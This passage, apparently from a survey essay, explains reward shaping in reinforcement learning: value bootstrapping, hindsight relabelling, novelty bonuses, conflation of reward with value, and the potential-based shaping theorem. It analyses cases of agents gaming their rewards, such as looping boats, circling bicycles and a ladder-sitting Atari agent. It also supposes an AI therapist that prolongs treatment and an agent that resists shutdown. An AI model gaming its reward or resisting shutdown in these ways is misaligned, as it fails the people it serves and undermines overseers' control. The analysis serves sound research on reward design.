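### Value estimates as intermediate feedback

Once an agent has found the reward, it need not depend on the reward alone. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return after each action. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the target

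$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which uses the agent's own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. This is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a corridor agent starts with all estimates at zero, replaces each estimate with its target, and chooses at random between actions with equal estimates. In its first episode, it learns only that going right from position 4 is worth 1. In its second, stepping from position 3 to position 4 raises the estimate for that step to 0.9, even though the step earns no reward. The first six episodes take 30, 21, 14, 9, 6 and 5 steps on average.

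So from the second episode on, reaching position 4 gives the agent feedback much as a reward would. When the reward is zero, the error that drives learning has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward. But bootstrapping can only spread value from a reward the agent has already found. In the length-20 corridor with resets, the same agent needs about 4.2 million moves to learn to play perfectly, and it makes half of them before its first success.

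### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling extracts information from episodes that never reach the goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduce it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row of $n$ bits, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the row matches a target. Forty bits have over a trillion settings, so an untrained agent will practically never see anything but −1. DQN solved the puzzle up to 13 bits by itself and up to 50 with relabelling.

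1. Give the policy and the value estimates the goal as an extra input, alongside the state.
2. Run an episode aimed at goal $g$ and store every transition with its reward for $g$.
3. Store the same transitions again with a goal $g'$ that the agent did reach, and recompute the rewards for $g'$.
4. Train on a random mixture of both.

A corridor agent that aims for position 5 and ends at position 3 has failed, but its episode shows how to reach position 3, so the episode can be relabelled with position 3 as its goal. The relabelled data are valid because the goal affects only the agent's actions, not how the environment responds to them. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

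Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The agent was rewarded only when the object was in the right place. The underlying algorithm, DDPG, failed at all three tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it. The best version replayed each transition with four or eight goals that the agent reached later in the same episode. The researchers also helped the agent learn the lifting task by starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper.

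Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the success signal with rewards based on the object's distance from its goal, or on the change in that distance. DDPG solved none of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling. They give two likely reasons. An agent can score well on distance without meeting the condition for success, and a distance reward penalises a clumsy agent for moving the box the wrong way. Some of their agents learned not to touch the box. These results are evidence against simple distance rewards, but not against dense reward in general. They note that successful work on hard manipulation tasks without demonstrations had usually relied on more complicated reward functions.

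Later work still builds on the method. *GCHR* (2025) describes relabelled transitions as a dense learning signal from episodes that had failed.

### Paying for novelty

Exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. E3B, one of two bonuses that Malegaonkar and colleagues tested, pays

$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t)$$

where $\phi(o_t)$ is a list of learned features of the current observation and the matrix $C_{t-1}$ summarises the features already seen in the episode. The bonus is large when the new features are unlike the old ones. In simple grid worlds it works roughly like a count of visits to each square. The other bonus, NovelD, pays only on the first visit to a state in each episode.

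In the invisible-path task with a reward for success alone, E3B raised the success rate of the memory network RetNet from 16% to 56%. It lowered the success rate of a network without memory from 6% to zero, since finding new squares doesn't help an agent that can't remember them. Another version added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. This didn't change the best policy, which never leaves the path, but every network learned to stay put, much like the robot arms that avoided the box, and success rates fell to zero. Adding E3B brought RetNet back to 55%.

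Seeking novelty is less useful when there are too many new things to see. A bonus based on visit counts led to some progress on Andrychowicz and colleagues' sliding task but none on their other two tasks. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong exploration methods never succeeded in a billion steps on a much harder task, stacking eight simulated cubes.

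### Learning from a single goal

Contrastive reinforcement learning can train an agent without reward. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) give the agent one example of the state they want, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and have it aim for that state in every episode. The formal objective is as sparse as possible. In an environment with discrete states, it is equivalent to a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else.

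The agent learns two representations, $\phi(s,a)$ for a state and action and $\psi(s_f)$ for a possible future state. Each is a list of numbers that a network computes. Training raises the product $\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)$ for states that followed the action and lowers it for states taken from elsewhere in the agent's experience. Every episode, successful or not, provides actions and later states to train on. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high $\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$ for the goal $g$.

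Random behaviour never solved any of Liu and colleagues' three robot tasks in 75 million steps, or 600,000 episodes. The contrastive agent first put a lid on a box after 3,197 attempts on average, a block in a bin after 9,329 and a peg in a hole after 15,895. By then it had learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. It also did much better than SAC, a standard algorithm, which was given a dense reward designed for each task. In different runs of the bin task, one agent slid the block against the wall and flicked it over, while another picked it up and dropped it in.

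Liu and colleagues could not explain why this worked. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, show that, if training aligns each $\phi(s,a)$ with the average representation of the states that follow, the policy is in effect maximising the discounted sum of a hidden dense reward:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(s) = \psi(s)^\top \psi(g)$$

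The agent seeks states that are similar to the goal in its own representation. At first, nearly every state looks like the goal. States that the agent visits without finding the goal become less similar to it, so the agent goes elsewhere. Once it has found the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar, and the agent returns to them. The same pattern appeared when Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the neural network with a simple table of representations, so it does not depend on a network's ability to generalise.

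C-Slerp, a system by Park, Son and colleagues, adds planning to contrastive learning. It computes a series of intermediate states between the current state and the goal, and the policy aims for the furthest one that seems within reach. The system learned to stack up to eight cubes, or five with a gripper, without any reward. When the number of intermediate states was fixed, it made little progress on the eight-cube tower.

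### Changing the reward during training

Designers can also change the density of the reward during training. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with a reward for reaching the goal and later add a potential-based reward for getting closer to it. They liken this to the way toddlers explore freely before they pursue particular aims. They tried switching about a twelfth, a sixth and a quarter of the way through training, and compared this with keeping one reward throughout and with switching from dense to sparse.

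| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse to dense, by time of switch | Dense to sparse, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7 / 63.4 / 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Cart and pole with a random goal | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 / 14.6 / 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm | 0.0 | 64.2 | 65.5 / 65.7 / 94.2 | 0.0 |

The best sparse-to-dense run beats every alternative in all three tasks, but the best time to switch differs by task. With the other switch times, the method is often no better than the dense reward alone, and for the lander it can be much worse. Park, Yang and colleagues conclude that the best time to switch lies within the first third of training, but all three times they compared fall in the first quarter, so these results can't show that a later switch would be worse.

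On the robot arm, an agent trained only on the sparse reward finished at zero, so agents probably learned little about the task itself in the sparse phase. That phase may have helped by giving them varied experience before the distance reward began to steer them in one direction.

### Traces in the finished policy

A policy trained on a sparse reward function can therefore still receive a dense training signal. These policies learned largely from value estimates, relabelled goals, novelty bonuses or similarity to the goal. Anyone who argues that a policy must care only about the final outcome, because only that outcome earned reward, overlooks these signals.

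In experiments by Bastankhah and colleagues, an intermediate signal directed the agent's behaviour. They gave a patch of floor in one room of a maze the same representation as the goal. The agent then visited that room much more and often made a detour through the patch, even in episodes where it reached the real goal. When they instead gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it. A less artificial test gave a similar result. When they placed partly trained agents nearer to the goal, the agents went to the closest region that resembled it, even if a shorter path led directly to the goal.

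Hindsight relabelling can also bias the learned policy. Blier and Ollivier add an action to an environment that sends the agent to a random place and leaves it stuck there. The action is a poor way to reach any particular goal, but relabelling counts it as a successful way to reach wherever the agent lands, so the agent learns to jump every time. Exploration bonuses can compete with the task. Malegaonkar and colleagues found that adding E3B reduced RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61% when agents already earned reward for progress along the invisible path. Neither of the bonuses they tested is potential-based, so adding either one may change which policy is best.

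Some of these effects should disappear with enough training. Correct value estimates are consistent with the sparse reward, so an agent that has learned them has no separate attraction to position 4. Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabelling introduces no such bias in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable. These effects are more likely to last when training stops early or when the intermediate signal favours a different policy from the task reward.

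Even a clear trace may not be a second terminal goal. Bastankhah and colleagues interpret similarity as the agent's belief about where the goal is. If so, an agent that heads for the patch is mistaken about the goal's location. The detours on the way to the real goal fit this interpretation less easily, but they do not rule it out, because the patch and the goal have the same representation and the agent may be unable to tell them apart.

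## Dense rewards that the agent pursues for their own sake

A bonus that a designer adds to the reward function counts towards the return, unlike value estimates and relabelled goals, so an agent that learns better will collect more of it. If the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, the best policy may be to keep collecting it and never finish the task.

### A bonus for each step towards the goal

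Suppose a designer wants the corridor agent to learn faster and adds a bonus $b$ for every move right. Moves left earn nothing, and reaching position 5 still earns 1 and ends the episode. An agent at position 4 that finishes earns $1 + b$. It could instead step left to position 3, step right again to collect another bonus, and repeat this forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is worth

$$0.9b + 0.9^3 b + 0.9^5 b + \dots = \frac{0.9\,b}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 4.74\,b$$

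Turning back is better than finishing when $4.74b > 1 + b$, which means the bonus $b$ only has to exceed about 27% of the main reward.

With $b = 0.3$, an agent that starts at position 0 gets a return of 1.88 if it reaches the goal. If it walks to position 4 and then moves back and forth between positions 3 and 4, it gets 1.96. The first four steps are the same either way, so an observer would see nothing wrong until the agent was one step from the goal.

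The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.618, turning back is better when

$$b > \frac{1 - \gamma^2}{\gamma + \gamma^2 - 1}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is only 0.02, and without discounting any positive bonus is too large. When $\gamma$ is below 0.618, no bonus is large enough to make turning back worthwhile. Raising the discount factor to give a distant goal more weight may therefore prevent the agent from ever reaching it.

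Knox gives an undiscounted version of this example in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. An agent on a grid earns 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, so its task is to make as many moves towards the goal as possible. Reaching the goal would end these rewards, so the agent gains by looping, repeatedly moving away and approaching again. If moves towards the goal earn 0 and all others earn −1, the agent no longer gains by looping. But the reward still depends on the designer's beliefs about which moves lead to the goal. If those beliefs are wrong, or someone moves the goal, the best policy follows the designer's mistaken route.

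### Bicycles, boats and cars

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that an agent rewarded for getting closer to the goal, rather than for reaching it, learned to ride in circles and never arrived. Circling can keep producing a net reward only if the agent loses less reward by riding away than it gains by riding back, which is also the problem in the corridor.

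OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

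DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. They did change it, but they were the game's own scoring system, not something the researchers had added to help the agent learn. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

Rewards for progress can also outweigh the penalty for a bad outcome. Knox compares a car that crashes on the way to its destination with one that stays parked. If each stretch of road earns a reward of 1 and a crash earns −1, a car that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while the parked car has a return of 0. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven gave the crashing car the higher return.

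In all these examples the reward function is at fault, because the unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended one. The boat's score is good evidence that circling earned more reward than finishing, but it does not show what the network represented.

### Mixing a little value into the reward

Designers usually reward an intermediate state because they expect it to lead to something good. In effect, they add part of the state's value to its reward. Marklund and colleagues call this "conflation" and show that in some environments even a small amount of it leads to the worst possible behaviour.

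They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run. Let $r$ be the true reward function, which covers only terminal goals, and let $r_*$ be the best average that any policy can achieve. The value $V_*(s)$ is the amount by which an optimal agent that starts in state $s$ will, in total, do better or worse than $r_*$ per step. A proxy reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

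$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The definition allows for $c$ and $k$ because rescaling the reward, or adding a constant to it, does not change how policies rank over an unlimited run.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 while it waits for an opportunity to move on. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. It can stay there or move to the terminal goal, where it earns a large reward $M$ and returns to the common state.

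Suppose $\varepsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$. A full round takes 17 steps on average, of which 15 are spent waiting, and earns $20 - 1 = 19$, or about 1.12 per step. This is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the agent gets if it stays at the instrumental goal forever.

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, compared with the common state | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
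| Proxy reward with $\beta = 0.15$ | 0 | 1.66 | 19.8 |

The instrumental goal has almost as much value as the terminal goal because an agent that gets there has already done the waiting. Mixing 15% of this value into the reward barely changes the reward for the terminal goal, but it turns the negative reward at the instrumental goal into a small positive one. An agent that keeps cycling now averages a proxy reward of $(1.66 + 19.8)/17 \approx 1.26$ per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages 1.66. Staying there is therefore the best policy under the proxy, even though it is the worst under the true reward.

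In this example the best policy changes when $\beta$ reaches about 0.13. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/100 and $M$ is 1,000, it changes at about 0.011. The small reward adds up to more because the agent can collect it at every step, whereas it can be at the terminal goal for at most one step in 17. If no waiting were necessary, a round would take three steps, and staying at the instrumental goal would be better only if the proxy reward there were more than 10, half the proxy reward at the terminal goal.

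Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state environment. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof in their extended version assumes that $\varepsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which for $\beta = 0.1$ means $\varepsilon$ below 1/30 and $M$ above 900. The table shows that far milder conditions can be enough.

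They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- It has states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often.
- It has states with high value that the agent can visit often, but whose true reward is well below average.

The theorem does not cover every environment with these properties, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real reward functions, which will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two properties are best used as a guide to where problems are likely.

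One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up from there. If the proxy rewards each short abstention, the therapist may get the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever, because a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward.

If designers want an agent to shut down, and the proxy also rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may do best by staying on and repeating those steps. The usual argument that agents will resist shutdown is that staying on helps them achieve some other goal. Here, the resistance would come from a reward meant to encourage shutdown.

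### How human choices put value into a learned reward

Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function that would explain many such choices. People choose partly by what is likely to happen after each clip, but the standard algorithm assumes that they compare only the reward earned within it.

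*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the difference with a robot that must reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. The standard model predicts that people will be indifferent between two clips in which the robot fails to reach the treasure, but real people are likely to prefer the clip in which it gets closer.

Marklund and colleagues work out what the algorithm then learns. Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, one to state $x$ and the other to state $y$. The reward for the starting state is the same in both clips, so a person who considers the future chooses $x$ with probability

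$$\sigma\big(V_*(x) - V_*(y)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The algorithm tries to explain the same choices with

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x) - \hat r(y)\big)$$

With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the two can match only if $\hat r$ equals $V_*$ plus a constant. The algorithm has then learned the value function as its reward, which is conflation with $\beta = 1$. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon = 1/15$, an agent that optimises this learned reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.08. With longer clips, which contain more actual reward, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

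This result depends on a model of how people choose, and real choices will be noisier and less consistent. But there is some evidence from agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018, using learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs, which suggests that the learned reward included the value of being near the key. They attribute a failure in another game, Private Eye, to a problem other than conflation. The agent kept moving back and forth below a suspect's window, and sometimes jumped and missed. They think the learned reward there covered "almost catching the suspect".

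One remedy, which Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024, is to change the assumption about how people choose. The algorithm scores each clip by its reward plus the value of its final state, and learns reward and value as separate functions. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a small remaining mixture causes failure.

A reward function can also encode advice about the means to a goal without creating a trap. The advantage of an action, $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, measures how far it falls short of the best action. If the corridor agent received this as its reward, every move right would earn 0 and every move left would earn a negative reward, so it could gain nothing by turning back. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and others found in 2024 that this reward preserves the optimal policies. But the agents they trained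 on learned approximations of the advantage did poorly.

### Final behaviour under sparse and dense rewards

Dense rewards are popular because they often work. The crystal-aligning agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* turns a crystal until one of its symmetry axes is within five degrees of an X-ray beam. Its reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}}$$

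where $d_t$ is the angle that remains between the crystal and the nearest target. It earns another 100 if it finishes within 50 steps. In simulation, agents with this reward quickly reached a success rate of 100%. The researchers also tried a penalty of 1 per step with the same final 100. Training was slower, but by the end the agents performed just as well.

Unlike the corridor bonus, this dense reward penalizes the agent for turning away from the target. The factor $\sqrt{t}$ makes the penalty slightly larger than the reward for turning back towards it afterwards, so an agent that is close to finishing gains nothing by retreating and approaching again.

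Dense and sparse rewards can lead to different behaviour. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot arms failed when trained with simple distance rewards, and Vasan and colleagues found that the final policies differed in quality. They trained 30 agents with each of three reward schemes on a simulated arm, once with an easy target and once with a hard one. Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, and agents with a reward of −1 per step learned slowest and least consistently. After training, however, the agents trained with −1 per step reached the easy target about three times as fast as the others and the hard one about twice as fast, and they stayed on the target for longer. On two real robot arms, agents trained with −1 per step were only marginally faster than agents trained with a guiding reward.

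Sparsity alone does not explain this result. Agents trained on the contact reward, which is also sparse, did worse than those given −1 per step and only about as well as those given the guiding reward, or slightly better. The schemes also differed in when an episode ended. With −1 per step, it ended once the arm had reached the target and almost stopped moving, while in the other two schemes every episode lasted 1,000 steps.

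The guiding reward also did not clearly become a goal in itself. On the hard task, agents trained with −1 per step earned more of the guiding reward than agents trained on it, so the latter had not found the best policy for their own reward function. Their slowness looks like a failure of learning, whereas the boat scored very well on the reward it was given.

A penalty per step is practical only if an untrained agent sometimes reaches the target by accident. Vasan and colleagues judged that reaching it 10 times in 20,000 steps would be enough. They chose time limits for four real robots with this threshold in mind, because the limit affects the number of hits. One arm averaged about 13 hits with a six-second limit and 8 with a thirty-second limit. All four robots learned to reach their targets from camera images after one to four and a half hours of experience.

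### Reward design by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty. At each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then had to return to the water before it could eat.

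Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Almost all of them (97%) added some form of shaping, even though all the available algorithms could learn from a reward given only for not being hungry.

One participant ranked the agent's states from best to worst and assigned rewards of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent keeps earning 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Quenching thirst was only a means to eating, but the reward made it worth doing even if the agent never ate. Most participants (83%) also graded states by how good each one seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

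When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions had an optimal policy that was also optimal for the real task. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. One function gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, although its designer had said during the session that a positive reward for this state was "not the way to go". It worked with adjacent corners, but with opposite corners its optimal policy was to stay hungry. This fits Marklund and colleagues' argument, because with a longer walk the agent can eat less often but can still collect the reward at the water as often as before.

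Trial and error can also overfit a reward function to the algorithm the designer is using. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried and rejected a function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a function that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms for one that scored about 1,000.

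A larger experiment ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a Q-learning agent did on the real task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. All of these results come from a single grid world, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. Still, they show that good behaviour in testing is weak evidence that a reward function describes the task correctly, since the same function may produce poor behaviour with a different algorithm or discount factor.

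Knox recommends writing a reward function for the task alone, putting any guidance in a second function, and plotting both returns during training. If the return with guidance rises while the return for the task falls, the agent is collecting the guidance rewards instead of doing the task well. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight published driving systems with shaped rewards, and none of the papers described the two kinds of reward separately.

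## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The bonus for each move right failed in the corridor because the agent lost nothing by moving left. One fix is to take the bonus back whenever the agent moves left. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the general form of this fix and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

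### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. For every move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent then receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential works like height on a hillside. A walker who climbs and comes back down has gained no height, whatever the route.

The theorem states that adding $F$ to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. To prove it, take a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up the extra rewards:

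$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Arriving at $s_1$ contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and leaving it one step later contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The terms for every intermediate state cancel in this way, so only those for the first and last states remain. In a run that never ends, the term for the latest state shrinks to zero over time if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

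The result covers bad policies as well as good ones. As Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, points out, every policy's action values satisfy

$$Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q'_\pi$ is the value with shaping. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the optimum therefore still falls 0.01 short.

The potential must be bounded, or shaping can change the best policy. Suppose an agent must choose between two endless one-way corridors. Any reward function, including one that favours the left corridor, can be written as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$, but $\Phi$ may grow so fast that $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not approach zero as $N$ grows.

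### Two uses of the same function

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so $\Phi$ runs from −5 at position 0 to 0 at position 5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent at position 4 that finishes gets $0.9 \times 0 + 1 = 1$ from shaping and 1 from the task, a return of 2. If it steps left instead, it gets $0.9 \times (-2) + 1 = -0.8$, and stepping right again earns $0.9 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.1$. Repeating this forever is worth

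$$\frac{-0.8 + 0.9 \times 1.1}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{0.19}{0.19} = 1$$

Finishing is better by 1, just as it is without shaping.

The loop earns about 0.19 in shaping reward per round trip. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common statement that a cycle earns no shaping reward. The theorem guarantees that looping cannot earn more shaping reward in total than any other behaviour does. The agent that finishes gets the same total in a single step.

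The optimal value function $V_*$ is a natural choice of potential because it measures how promising each state is. With $\Phi = V_*$, the total reward for each move in the corridor equals the move's advantage, so an agent could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. But if the designer simply adds $V_*(s')$ to the task reward each time the agent enters a state $s'$, an agent at position 4 collects 0.9 and 1 in turn by moving back and forth.

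| Added to the task reward | Finish from position 4 | Loop between 3 and 4 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Minus the distance, as a potential | 2 | 1 |
| $V_*$, as a potential | 0 | −1 |
| $V_*$, as a reward for each state entered | 1 | 9.47 |

The last row shows the conflation of reward and value that Marklund and colleagues describe, and 11% of $V_*$ would be enough to make looping better. The potential contains the same information but doesn't make looping better, because the agent has to give up a state's value when it leaves. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same comparison for robots learning to walk, using one function either as a direct reward or as a potential.

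The discount factor in $F$ matters too, because the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ equals the correct term plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, a small extra reward for each state entered. With $\Phi = V_*$, this extra reward reduces the advantage of finishing over looping from 1 to about 0.05. With $\Phi = 2V_*$, looping becomes better than finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests reward functions written by a language model and notes that these functions do not enforce the discount correction and so are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

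### In what sense no other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still harmless in a given task. In the corridor at $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 0.2 for each move right is not potential-based, but it is too small to make looping worthwhile. It becomes large enough if the reward at position 5 drops from 1 to 0.5, so a designer who uses such a bonus has to check it against the task.

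*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that any safe $F$ must be potential-based, starting from a task with no reward. Every policy is optimal in that task, so every policy must remain optimal once $F$ is added. All endless runs from a state $s$ must then have the same return under $F$, since otherwise an agent able to choose between two of them would prefer one. If we call this common return $-\Phi(s)$, a run that moves first to $s'$ has the return $F(s,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$, which must also equal $-\Phi(s)$. Rearranging gives the potential-based form, $F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

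The proof needs environments in which the agent can make that choice. Ng and colleagues allowed for any state leading to any other. Jenner and colleagues require much less, only that wherever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. Their version therefore applies when the designer knows that the environment is a grid without teleportation, but doesn't know where the walls are.

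The converse applies to rewards that depend only on the current transition. Exploration bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, and there are other ways to keep some of them from changing the best policy. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus, adjusted for the discount, before the episode ends. The bonuses then add up to zero over any episode, but the agent still receives them early.

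### The potential where an episode ends

When an episode stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish, and the agent's actions affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the exit with no reward has the higher shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1.

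The same thing can happen with a single exit. If the designer subtracts 2 from every potential in the corridor, including position 5's, finishing from position 4 returns 2.2 and looping returns 3.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. When the potential of position 5 is set back to zero, finishing returns 4 and looping returns 3, so the gap is 1 again. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode in an ordinary state, which can keep its usual potential in other episodes. Bahrpeyma adds that a designer who learns the potential from data must impose this condition explicitly, because learning does not guarantee it.

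### Shaping as a set of initial estimates

The theorem compares finished policies. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows what the shaping does during Q-learning. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates $Q$. A second receives no shaping but starts with $Q' = Q + \Phi$, so that each state's potential is added to the estimates for all its actions. After the same experience, the first learner's error is

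$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and the second's is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

These are equal, because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$ and can be taken outside the maximum. Both learners therefore make the same update, and their estimates always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the two learners behave identically if they choose by comparing estimates within a state. This includes learners that always take the best-looking action and learners that sometimes take a random one. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods, but the result concerns learners that keep a table of estimates, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks.

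A safe potential can therefore be a very bad starting guess. The corridor's Q-learning agent, which starts with all estimates at zero and picks at random only between equal ones, took 30 steps on average in its first episode. With minus the distance to the goal as a potential, an agent that steps left at position 0 stays where it is and gets $0.9 \times (-5) + 5 = 0.5$. Its estimate for going left is now higher than its estimate for going right, which is still zero because it has never tried it, so it walks into the wall forever. A first step left at any later position traps it in a loop in the same way. It reaches the goal only if its first step from each of the five positions is to the right, which has a probability of 1 in 32.

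Occasional random actions would eventually get this agent unstuck. But a correct measure of distance causes the problem, even though the theorem's guarantee still holds. In Wiewiora's terms, the agent starts with estimates between −5 and −1, far below the true values, so whatever it tries first tends to look better than the alternatives. He notes that starting with estimates below the optimal values can make the time needed to find a goal exponential, while starting above them keeps that time polynomial in deterministic environments.

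Raising the potential of positions 0 to 4 by 6 has this effect. Each wrong move then returns less than the agent estimated, so it tries the other direction. Its first episode takes 9.5 steps on average, though it needs more episodes to correct its high estimates. The optimal policy is the same throughout. This effect may help explain Müller and Kudenko's 2025 observation, reported by Bahrpeyma, that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning.

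### The shaped reward inside the learner

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate $V(s)$ of each state's value and compute, after every step, the temporal-difference error

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

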